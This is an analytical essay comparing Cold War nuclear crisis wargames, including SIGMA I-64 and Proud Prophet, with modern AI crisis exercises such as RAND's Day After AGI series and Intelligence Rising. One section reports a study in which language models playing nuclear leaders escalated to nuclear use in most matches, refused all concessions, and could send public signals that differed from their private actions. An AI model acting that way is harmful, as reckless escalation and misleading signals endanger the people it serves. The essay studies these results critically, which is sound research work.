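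However DETEX is classified, it is strong evidence of restraint. The control team in Schelling's games had rarely managed to provoke players with false information, and DETEX's organisers had no more success by changing how attractive and risky the weapon was.

Ludvik also complains that neither the article nor its online appendix describes the scenarios in enough detail. Refusing to use nuclear weapons isn't surprising if nobody had much reason to use them. The appendix describes POLEX I, the first game in the set, only as the "Poland crisis". Ludvik points out that NATO stayed out when Soviet troops crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and that its failure to use nuclear weapons then isn't very surprising.

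POLEX I was probably Bloomfield's 1958 game about Poland at Endicott House. If so, Ludvik's suspicion looks right, because the organisers had expected that crisis to go to the United Nations. The Berlin games of 1961 were a much harder test because American and Soviet forces were already fighting each other.

The 26 games are also not 26 independent pieces of evidence. The same Pentagon agency ran several of them, and some officials played more than once. Ludvik adds that players such as McGeorge Bundy had also been through real crises in which nuclear use was possible. That makes them better stand-ins for a president's advisers, but it also means that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have influenced many of the later games. The set stops in 1972, eleven years before Proud Prophet, which ended in catastrophe.

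Pauly has been putting the game records online, so other researchers can check his coding and look up the missing scenarios.

### When the enemy had no nuclear weapons

SIGMA I-64 is the only game in which practicality was the sole reason for nuclear restraint. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, and China didn't test its first until October 1964, six months after the game. The Soviet Union could have retaliated on their behalf, but Pauly didn't code deterrence as a reason in this game. As far as the record shows, the players' restraint did not depend on mutual vulnerability.

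The meaning of "practicality" is less obvious here. Players in some of Pauly's games thought conventional weapons would be more effective, but in SIGMA I-64 conventional bombing was failing. Its players may have seen no target whose destruction would end the insurgency. If Ford was right about where the Viet Cong got their strength, using larger bombs on the North would not have weakened the insurgency either.

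Losing wasn't enough to make the players use nuclear weapons. Myers's "grave question" after SIGMA II-64 also suggests that Americans were reluctant to use them, since he treated that reluctance as a real constraint.

This kind of restraint lasts only as long as the weapon seems useless, so it can disappear quickly. The SIGMA players feared a massive Chinese intervention, and an invading army would have offered targets that scattered guerrillas did not. Ludvik notes that deterrence and practicality both depend heavily on the military situation in the scenario. The finding from SIGMA I-64 may therefore apply to little beyond guerrilla wars.

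Reputation should carry over more easily, because it needs only an audience whose opinion matters to the players. It isn't among the reasons for restraint in SIGMA I-64, even though Control had Ho Chi Minh shame the United States at the United Nations over conventional bombs. Since reputation was never the only reason in any of the 26 games, it's hard to know how much restraint it could produce on its own.

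In an AI crisis, restraint based on practicality would be even less reassuring than restraint based on deterrence, because governments want advanced AI for its usefulness. Concern for reputation looks more promising, but it would restrain a government only if that government expected other countries to notice what it was doing and object.

### Does silence about ethics mean there was no taboo?

Ludvik thinks policymakers who held a strong moral taboo would have mentioned it in their discussions. Because Pauly found so few ethical arguments, Ludvik concludes that most policymakers hardly shared such a taboo, if it existed.

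That conclusion may be premature, because people rarely argue against something nobody has proposed, so a very strong taboo could leave few traces in the record. Officials may also have found it easier to raise a moral objection as a practical one. An officer too embarrassed to tell colleagues at the Pentagon that something is wrong can still warn that the allies would not accept it.

The reputation argument is evidence of some kind of norm. Players who feared condemnation presumably believed that other people thought using nuclear weapons was wrong. In up to eight games, the players apparently took such a norm into account, whether or not they held it themselves.

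Pauly's counts therefore neither refute nor support Emery's view that RAND's players had moral intuitions they never put into words. Transcripts can't confirm a taboo that doesn't show in what people say. Schelling recalled that players saw nuclear weapons as different from all others, but his recollection doesn't explain why.

### Officials and students

Undergraduates at Stanford played similar games in the 1960s, and Pauly found the officials much more cautious than the students. Ludvik considers this difference and the lack of support for a nuclear taboo the study's two solid findings. The difference suggests that surveys of the public are a poor substitute for evidence about the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

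Davison's bold writers became cautious once they played a government, but playing a role can't be the whole explanation, because the Stanford students did so too. Officials must have brought something else with them, perhaps a better understanding of what a nuclear war would involve, or the knowledge that colleagues would remember what they had done. Cautious people may also be more likely to reach high office.

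The games were similar but not identical, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios or the umpires. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) include recruitment and bias among the problems that researchers using games must address. The safest conclusion is that a crisis exercise played by students may make escalation look more likely than it would be among officials. But today's officials might be less cautious than Pauly's players, many of whom were old enough to remember Hiroshima.

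### Language models as players

Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced all the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958 to 1962. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all three.

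In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's current move before choosing its own.

The models played 21 matches totaling 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the matches, and 76 percent reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

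Payne's games had very different rules from Pauly's, as well as different players, so the contrast between Payne's 95 percent and the restraint in Pauly's games is not enough to conclude that language models are far more reckless than officials. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won outright. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but no umpire could rule that the winner's allies had deserted it.

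In this respect, Payne's simulation is closer to the RAND mathematicians' game, in which the rules rewarded striking first and human players started nuclear wars. Officials playing by Payne's rules might also have used nuclear weapons more often than they did in the Pentagon's games. The players can't account for all of the difference between Payne's results and Pauly's.

Payne's own experiment offers better evidence, since the rules stayed the same while the players changed. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn match. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against a copy of itself for all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. This match was the only one of the 21 in which neither side used a nuclear weapon.

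GPT-5.2, however, was much less restrained in matches with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 percent of its matches without one. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the model's behavior in matches without a deadline would have been a poor guide to its behavior in matches with one.

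In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work with wargames, respond to the headlines about Payne's results. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment, and argue that matches like Payne's provide data about language models, not about the people who would fight a war.

They also suggest why the models escalate. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials are more candid about their doubts in private, but little of that reaches the training data.

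This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because all three models had presumably learned from much of the same strategic literature and they behaved very differently. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer, made GPT-5.2 more reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline then overcame this reluctance. Panda and Reddie reverse this hypothesis when they say it explains why models are eager to escalate.

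Payne agrees that researchers need to compare models with human players before using the models to study human crises, and considers 21 matches too few for firm statistics on every finding. Researchers could use Pauly's records for this comparison by giving a model the situation papers from SIGMA I-64 and checking whether it makes the same choices as the officers, for the same reasons. The model would probably know how the Vietnam War turned out, so agreement with the officers would be less informative than a clear difference.

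## Proud Prophet, 1983

The officials in Pauly's records mostly avoided using nuclear weapons, but the records stop in 1972. In June 1983, several hundred Americans played out a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in a top-secret game called Proud Prophet, which ended in general nuclear war. Schelling, whose Berlin players had fought without nuclear weapons, proposed the game and ran Control. The Secretary of Defense secretly took part.

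### The hidden players

Schelling had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it, according to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room. Schelling did run the Berlin games in those years, so McNamara presumably objected to something larger or more senior. In November 1981 Schelling discussed the idea with Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The game would test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. Weinberger and Jones would take part personally, which would address Kaysen's complaint that no top government officials had played in the first Berlin game.

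Weinberger agreed, but he thought people would play differently if they knew he was involved. He also worried that a leak would alert the Soviets at a tense time. The organisers therefore used stand-ins. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst, sat in for Weinberger, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, for General John Vessey, who had by then replaced Jones. Weinberger and Vessey made the final decisions out of sight.

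Karber was more than a stand-in, because Weinberger had put him in charge of the new Strategic Concepts Development Center at the National Defense University, a small group that advised the secretary privately. General Jones had suggested such a group with Andrew Marshall, who had helped draft the rules of the RAND social scientists' game in the 1950s. Proud Prophet grew out of the group's analysis of rival strategies for countering the Soviet Union. According to the Hoover Institution's archive entry, the group also fed issues of interest to Weinberger into the scenario, so Weinberger influenced the scenario as well as responding to it.

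Preparations took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game on mobilising industry. The players came from the State Department, the CIA, the armed services and the major military commands. Defence officials, intelligence analysts and others played Red, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Blue used a modified version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war, and NATO's actual doctrine, set out in the 1967 document MC 14/3.

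MC 14/3 set out three stages of NATO's response to an attack. In direct defence, NATO would try to defeat the attack at the level of violence the enemy had chosen. If that failed, it would turn to deliberate escalation, which could include nuclear weapons. The last stage was general nuclear response, a massive attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, its cities and industry. Players in most crisis games had to invent their own moves, but Blue in Proud Prophet started with a doctrine for how to escalate.

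The dates are slightly unclear. According to War Room, the fighting phase began on 13 June and ran around the clock for twelve days "over seven weeks". Twelve continuous days would have ended on 24 June, which fits the Hoover Institution's date of June 1983, so the seven weeks may be the length of the imagined war. If they were seven real weeks, play lasted until about the end of July. The difference matters for judging the players, because they would have been more tired after twelve days of continuous play than if they had gone home for several days between sessions.

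### From Bonn to general nuclear war

Red opened with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to establish who was responsible, and attribution is also a problem in AI exercises. Blue then expected an invasion and put its forces in defensive positions along the whole West German border. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies attacked soon afterwards. Red may have mistaken Blue's deployment for preparation to attack, or it may have planned to invade from the start.

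NATO held with conventional forces, though its position in the north, near the Dutch-Belgian border, was shaky. NATO aircraft were attacking Soviet tanks, so Red used chemical weapons on the air bases to reduce the number of flights. Red probably saw this as a way to win the conventional battle, but to Blue it was Red's second use of a weapon of mass destruction.

When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes these as the kind of small weapon that people believed could keep escalation under control. The Americans meant the shells to halt the tanks and persuade the Soviets to accept a ceasefire, which they assumed a limited strike would do.

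Red fired nuclear weapons back to stop reinforcements from reaching the front. That choice of target suggests that Red took the shells as the start of nuclear fighting on the battlefield and kept fighting. Red either didn't notice an offer to stop or didn't accept it.

The front then stabilised, which looks in hindsight like the best chance to end the war. Instead, both sides escalated to longer-range theatre nuclear weapons and destroyed ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe, with especially heavy damage in Poland. It's unclear which side escalated first. Ports and bridges carry reinforcements, so each team may have believed it was only protecting its own line by destroying them, while the other saw its country's supply routes destroyed far behind the fighting.

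In RAND's European exercises, the control team had screened every message, and Averch and Lavin counted poor communication among the causes of escalation. Proud Prophet's teams explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but still didn't trust each other's explanations.

The teams then aimed strategic nuclear weapons at military targets such as the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad. The strikes also destroyed cities, and the other team had to respond to that damage even if the attacker could tell itself that it was sparing civilians. William Langewiesche wrote in a New York Times article, quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, that Paris, London, Brussels and every major German and Polish city were destroyed, and that the war also reached neutral Sweden, several Asian countries, Hawaii and Alaska.

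Throughout, the players took care to spare the continental United States and European Russia. War Room extends this to the whole European Soviet Union, but that can't be right, since Baltiysk was Soviet territory and Langewiesche also lists Belarus and the Baltic republics among the places hit. The teams seem to have treated attacks on the two heartlands as a threshold even during a nuclear war. Blue eventually crossed it when Weinberger ordered a general nuclear response, after Western Europe was in ruins and the team had used up the first two stages of its doctrine.

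### How much of this is on record?

The government released the after-action report in December 2012, but the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* calls it "massively excised". The released text leaves out the findings and their real-world implications. Most of the story comes from *The Second Nuclear Age*, a book by the strategist Paul Bracken, who was the game's chronicler, and from a 2022 interview with Karber. Langewiesche's article is the other main source, though it may not be independent of Bracken and Karber.

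Bracken and Karber were both at the game, and both describe a war that ended in nuclear catastrophe, so that outcome is fairly certain. The motives behind particular moves are less certain, because Karber was recalling them 39 years later and had helped create the game. Karber is also a key witness to Weinberger's decisions, because he sat in for Weinberger.

The accounts disagree about which side escalated to major nuclear war. Karber says that the Soviets answered limited nuclear strikes with massive retaliation. In the sequence of moves, however, Red at first replied in kind, and Lawyers, Guns & Money describes that first Soviet escalation as slight. In Bracken's account, Weinberger and Vessey's actions started the major nuclear war. Karber may have been summing up everything Red did after the first shells. If the sequence is right, the game resembles RAND's European exercises, in which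 Red matched Blue's moves until Blue escalated sharply.

The death toll comes from Bracken, who wrote that the initial exchanges killed half a billion people and that at least as many more would have died from radiation and starvation. War Room gives half a billion as the toll of the whole war, which is at most half of Bracken's total. Neither figure comes with a calculation. The toll also depends on the casualty estimates the organisers used. American target planners of the period tended to count damage from blast and neglect fire and radiation, so if the organisers borrowed their methods, the immediate toll could be too low. The toll indicates the scale of the disaster, but we can learn little from it about how the players behaved.

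### Signals that seemed clear

The best-documented finding is in the released part of the official report, which concludes that signals one side believes are simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Because passages are blacked out, it is unclear which signals the organisers had in mind, but the nuclear shells and the hotline messages are obvious candidates.

The last four words of that quotation matter because Red and Blue were both made up of Americans who worked in national security and spoke the same language. If they misread each other, real Soviet and American leaders would probably have misread each other more. The finding fits what Schelling had acknowledged after the Camp David game about communicating through force.

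Karber also concluded that American ideas about the Soviets "did not fit reality", but the game can't establish that, because no Soviets played in it. It can show that Blue expected one response to a limited nuclear strike while the American specialists playing Red thought another more likely. That was still worth knowing, since it meant people inside the government already had reasons to doubt the strategy.

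Real war plans would have made limited strikes even harder to interpret. According to Frank Miller, a Pentagon strategist cited by the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders could not have distinguished a "limited" American option from a major attack. The SIOP was also supposed to let a president spare cities, but planners had defined a city in a way that meant the strike would have destroyed them anyway. A president could therefore have ordered restraint that the Soviets would not have seen. Proud Prophet's modified SIOP may or may not have had the same faults.

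The hotline broke down during an earlier exercise, Ivy League 82, held in March 1982 with former Secretary of State William Rogers acting as president. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, recommended preparing in advance for the hotline's use. A CIA critic complained that people had sent messages, probably over the hotline, without caring who would read them. Better preparation could have fixed the breakdown, but the problem in Proud Prophet was harder to fix because the messages arrived and the recipients didn't believe them.

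### Did the game change American strategy?

Bracken says the game led Weinberger and Vessey to immediately throw out many strategic concepts they found irresponsible or beyond American capabilities. War Room lists two of these concepts, launch on warning (firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack) and the early use of nuclear weapons. An encyclopedia article, *Proud Prophet*, also describes attention shifting to conventional forces, rapid reinforcement of Europe, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

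The game cannot have caused the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced on 23 March 1983, almost three months before play began. The claim about early nuclear use is also too strong if it refers to official policy, because NATO kept MC 14/3 until 1991, though Weinberger may well have become less willing to follow it.

Launch on warning did not disappear either. In 1982, according to the National Security Archive, military planners regarded it as a matter for the military and had made it virtually automatic, whatever the president's briefing papers implied. Reagan got a real option to launch under attack only later in the decade, which improved presidential control over the practice without ending it.

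Weinberger also insisted on smaller nuclear attack options, which became available in the late 1980s. This is odd if the game had taught him that limited strikes don't work. It makes more sense if he had learned that the existing plans offered a president little except enormous attacks. But presidents and their advisers had been asking for smaller options since the Kennedy administration, so Weinberger could have wanted them without the game.

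Bracken also credits Proud Prophet with moderating the Reagan administration's rhetoric and thinking about nuclear war. Nobody knows whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on the game, and other causes are enough to explain a change of tone without it. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years, and before he took office his advisers had wondered whether he would retaliate on warning of a Soviet attack. His government gradually realised how much the Soviets had feared an American first strike in 1983, and by 1985 it had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev.

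Bracken makes a narrower claim that is easier to believe, which is that Weinberger mainly learned the government was "woefully unprepared" for a crisis because it didn't understand how one would develop. Weinberger had given the orders himself, which would have made the result much harder for him to dismiss than SIGMA I-64 was for LeMay, who could say other people had rigged it.

### Why did this game end in catastrophe?

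A different attitude in Control is unlikely to explain why Proud Prophet differed from other games, since Schelling ran Control. In a 1986 interview, three years after Proud Prophet, he described how rarely players came near using nuclear weapons. The game was still secret, so he could hardly have mentioned it as an exception.

The obvious difference is that Proud Prophet put its players into a war. Teams in many earlier games could avoid fighting, as the players at MIT did in 1960, but Blue lost that choice once Red invaded. But war alone is not a sufficient explanation, because American and Soviet forces fought intensely in the Berlin games and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

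The scenario also weakened the reasons for restraint that Pauly found in earlier games. Officers in SIGMA I-64 saw little use for nuclear weapons against guerrillas, but massed tanks breaking through a front are an obvious target. Red had already used biological and chemical weapons, so Blue could hope that the world would blame Red for what followed. Before the first nuclear shell was fired, the fear of retaliation should have been as strong as ever. Once Soviet nuclear weapons were landing on NATO territory, holding back could no longer entirely prevent retaliation.

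Existing war plans probably did most to drive the escalation in Proud Prophet. DETEX's players saw no point in using small nuclear weapons, even though the organisers had tried to make them attractive. In Proud Prophet, Blue's doctrine made escalation the next step once conventional defence failed. The game was meant to test that doctrine, and much of it would have gone untested if Blue had refused to go beyond conventional weapons. Lawyers, Guns & Money argues instead that nuclear war has no natural stopping point, but the teams found one when they spared each other's heartlands, and Blue's doctrine included a further stage beyond it.

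The game also left the final decision to Weinberger and Vessey, whereas a real order to use nuclear weapons would have had to come from the president. Reagan was especially hostile to the idea of making such a decision. He might have given in under the same pressure, but Proud Prophet provides little evidence of what he would have done.

Langewiesche writes that the players became "genuinely angry" and that neither side would consider surrender. This fits poorly with Emery's view that realism made RAND's social scientists feel the weight of their decisions and hold back. Proud Prophet had real war plans, hundreds of professionals and the actual Secretary of Defense, yet it ended far worse than the RAND games. Immersion can evidently make players vengeful as well as careful, perhaps depending on whether the other side has just destroyed their cities.

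All of these explanations concern a single game. Even if Proud Prophet had been no more dangerous than the 26 games in Pauly's set, one catastrophe in 27 games would not be very surprising. A more recent study of a war between the United States and China illustrates how much chance or small decisions can matter. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, its organisers ran the game fifteen times, and three runs ended in general nuclear war. Somebody who saw only one run might have concluded that general nuclear war was inevitable or that the conflict wasn't especially dangerous, depending on which run they saw.

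War Room argues that Proud Prophet was not an aberration and cites games in 2004 and 2018 with similar outcomes. Two more games are weak support without a count of comparable games that ended differently. Ivy League 82 also ended in a massive nuclear exchange, but it doesn't support the argument because its planners had written a nuclear strike on North America into the exercise by May 1981, ten months before play began.

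## How AI crisis exercises took over the format

RAND's AI exercises take about a dozen people and two hours, whereas Proud Prophet took several hundred players and a year and a half of preparation. The AI exercises follow a method that RAND devised just after the Cold War to find out what people in Washington thought about nuclear proliferation. The method's designers deliberately left out the opposing team. Intelligence Rising, a British game, kept rival teams but added scores, rules and dice.

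### The "Day After" method

When the Soviet Union broke up, the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises that RAND ran for the Air Force, with scenarios covering the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. The 239 participants came from the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies, Congress, newspapers and research institutes.

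Groups of six to twelve people played the president's advisers, meeting just before a session of the National Security Council. On "the day of", they dealt with a sudden nuclear danger, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons. On "the day after", someone had used a nuclear weapon. The exercise then went back months or years to "the day before", and the groups considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. At each step, each group wrote a decision memo to the president.

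RAND's researchers had considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They saw that this would test participants' ideas against other people's, but rejected it because each game might develop differently, making the groups' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the staff from watching the players. They also rejected a literature review, interviews and a questionnaire.

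Those alternatives are mostly ways of collecting opinions. The researchers wanted to survey the people who help make defence policy in Washington, so leaving out Red was a sensible choice. Most participants wanted to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises. In the Middle East and Korea, where they saw American interests at stake, the dominant view favoured military action, preferably without nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues said they had probably found the main schools of thought, but they claimed no statistical weight for the findings.

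The method soon spread to other subjects. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) applied it to attacks through computer networks, a field they described as still imprecisely defined. About thirty years later, RAND turned to AI crises, a subject that could also be called imprecisely defined.

### The Day After AGI series

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead. RAND therefore uses its exercises to explore what officials would need to know in such a crisis, what capabilities they would want, and which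 plans they would wish they already had.

In a typical session, ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players represent the interests of their departments but don't have to imitate any real official. They need no preparation, because an expert briefs them on a crisis set twelve to eighteen months in the future and answers their questions. They discuss what the government should try to achieve, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.

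The second turn brings more news, usually bad. The group repeats the process and then reviews its first advice. In some sessions, the players end by asking what could have prevented the crisis, much like the old "day before" step. Notetakers record the discussion throughout. They also note capabilities and plans that the discussion only implies would be useful, so the final report may include items that no player asked for.

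By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, with about thirteen people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says RAND has now run hundreds of simulations.

The subjects vary widely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, and Smith and colleagues cover four about a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 people dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption.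 These four reports account for 46 sessions, a small part of the total. They summarise the players' discussions instead of reproducing them, so they are less useful than the stenographers' notes of the 1960s for studying the players' reasons.

### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a role-play about AI strategy. The game that grew out of it, Intelligence Rising, was completely free-form until mid-2019, when its designers added rules. RAND's social scientists had made the opposite change in the 1950s, giving up numbers to make more room for judgment. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games played between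 September 2020 and July 2024.

Most games have four teams, playing the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on others. A team may keep either choice secret, and all teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. The facilitator then determines the results using personal judgment, dice, and scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

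Suppose China uses an action to secretly break into Alphabet's computers. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power and rolls a die. If the attack succeeds, China gets some of Alphabet's research, and Alphabet's players may not find out until China uses it. The tree ends in what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another roll helps decide whether it is safe.

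The companies almost always began to race when everyone's research was public. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but often cut corners as they neared the end. The American and Chinese teams usually formed blocs with their own country's companies. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Nuclear weapons were used in a few games. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team ever chose to delay for safety reasons.

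Secrecy made the games' endings more volatile. Stealing a rival's algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, was one of the most common actions, and teams that had neglected security could lose their lead in the last turn. The facilitators also noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggested this might be because everyone could see the forces, which would fit the idea that visible capabilities had a calming effect in the Cold War games.

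Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and tell it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one party with a large research programme cheated. The games that went best had early cooperation, treaties with strict verification or a pause before the last stage of development, but even their endings typically depended on a dice roll.

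### How much of the race was in the rules?

The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and they gave each team victory conditions. The racing was therefore partly a premise of the game, just as the advantage of striking first was a premise of the RAND mathematicians' game. The compliance check also introduced the idea of cheating to players who might not have thought of it.

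The refusal to delay deployment came at the end of the game, the point at which Schelling worried that players would feel free to take risks. A team in Intelligence Rising that waited could lose its chance to win, and its players would not have to live with the consequences of deploying. A real company would face some of the same pressure from its competitors, but it would have to live with those consequences.

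Behaviour that the rules didn't require is better evidence. The organisers presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the players on both spent most turns planning together at the same table. The attacks by the bloc in second place are also some evidence of how a losing side reasons, because no script required a team to decide that a rival's success would threaten its own survival.

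The facilitators acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The same three people designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the study, and they say they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They regularly exchanged experiences, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest.

The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Players were more comfortable acting as Western leaders than as Chinese ones. The facilitators observed that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States in the games, but given who was playing, this is mostly evidence of how Westerners imagine China, just as Cold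 War Red teams showed how Americans imagined the Soviet Union.

Intelligence Rising is also mainly a teaching game, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its findings are useful as a list of ways a race could go wrong, but they aren't evidence of how often real governments would behave as the players did. The facilitators would like other teams to build similar games so the results can be compared.

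### What disappears when Red does

The two kinds of AI exercise kept different parts of the Cold War format:

| Exercise | Teams | Players | Duration | Does Red react? | Who judges the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA I-64 | Blue, Red and Yellow (China) | About 45 | Two moves over four days | Yes | Control |
| The Day After, 1993 | One, the president's advisers | 6–12 in a group | Three steps | There is no Red | Nobody, since the scenario is fixed |
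| Day After AGI | One, the Principals Committee | 10–16 | Two turns in two hours | There is no Red | Nobody, since the second turn is scripted |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually four, two states and two companies | Usually 8–12 | About four and a half hours on average | Yes, every team does | The facilitator, with scores and dice |

A Day After AGI session records the advice each group gives the president, but no one plays the foreign government that would respond. If one group recommends disabling a foreign data centre and another, facing the same crisis, recommends calling Beijing, both get the same second briefing, so nobody learns whether the attack would have started a war or whether the call would have helped.

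SIGMA I-64 could show how a conflict escalates because a separate team, in another room, chose North Vietnam's moves. If the Pentagon had used the Day After format, the bombing would have been only a written recommendation, and the organisers would have had to write Hanoi's response before the session started. An organiser who shared Rostow's theory might well have written that Hanoi gave way.

The script also makes it harder for players to learn from their own decisions. At the end of a session, the facilitator asks them to reassess their first response in light of the second turn, but that response had no effect on the second turn. A group that urged restraint and then heard that the crisis had worsened may conclude that restraint failed, even though the crisis would have worsened whatever the group said. Jones's warning about teams that never face the consequences of a move applies here,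 because a player can recommend a risky action without having to deal with the reply.

The advice players give in these sessions, whether aggressive or cautious, is evidence of what such people might tell a president at the start of a crisis. It can't show whether two governments following that advice would end up fighting, which is the question the Cold War games are most useful for studying.

### The case for two hours and one team

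Few cabinet-level officials could spare the days or weeks that many Cold War games took, and even in SIGMA II-64 some senior players took part only briefly. A two-hour session with no preparation is much easier to fit into an official's day, which is a large part of the argument for the design.

It is also easy to repeat. The result of a single Cold War game may reflect one forceful player, as when Walt Rostow talked over the rest of the Blue team. If ten groups get the same briefing and all ask for the same missing information, one person's personality is an unlikely explanation. The fixed script helps because every group reacts to the same events, which is the reason the 1993 researchers gave for doing without an opponent.

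Smith and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what expertise an AGI crisis will require, so RAND wants to hear from many kinds of people. This is a good argument, and it's why the sessions mix AI specialists with people who know about diplomacy, trade or the armed forces.

Breadth does make the participants somewhat less senior. Current or former government principals filled seven of the 50 places in the four sessions on rogue AI agents, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One session had eleven current or former officials and no analysts, and another had eleven analysts and one official. Pauly found officials much more cautious than students, so analysts may not choose as officials would either. A report that combines such groups is more reliable as a list of problems than as a guide to what a cabinet would decide.

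Repeating the exercise also doesn't remove a bias that every session shares. The organisers look for capabilities and plans that the government lacks, and unsurprisingly find many. Players have little reason to leave a capability off the list if they never have to use it against an opponent. An opponent might show that a wanted "counterattack option" provokes the response its owner fears.

Smith and colleagues propose running the same scenario again with one change, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing the two runs would show whether that capability changes players' advice. Cold War organisers rarely did this, but sessions are now cheap enough to repeat.

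Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest also using short discussion games to find out which scenarios deserve a longer game. That seems the best division of labour. RAND could use its hundreds of sessions to identify the decisions that players find hardest, then have two teams play through a few of them over several days. Without the longer games, the series will keep adding to what is known about advice but will add very little about escalation.

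### German, Dutch and French officials

RAND took the Day After method to European governments in exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. There were three sessions, one each for Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing members of a cabinet in each.

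In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anybody could download and run it, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

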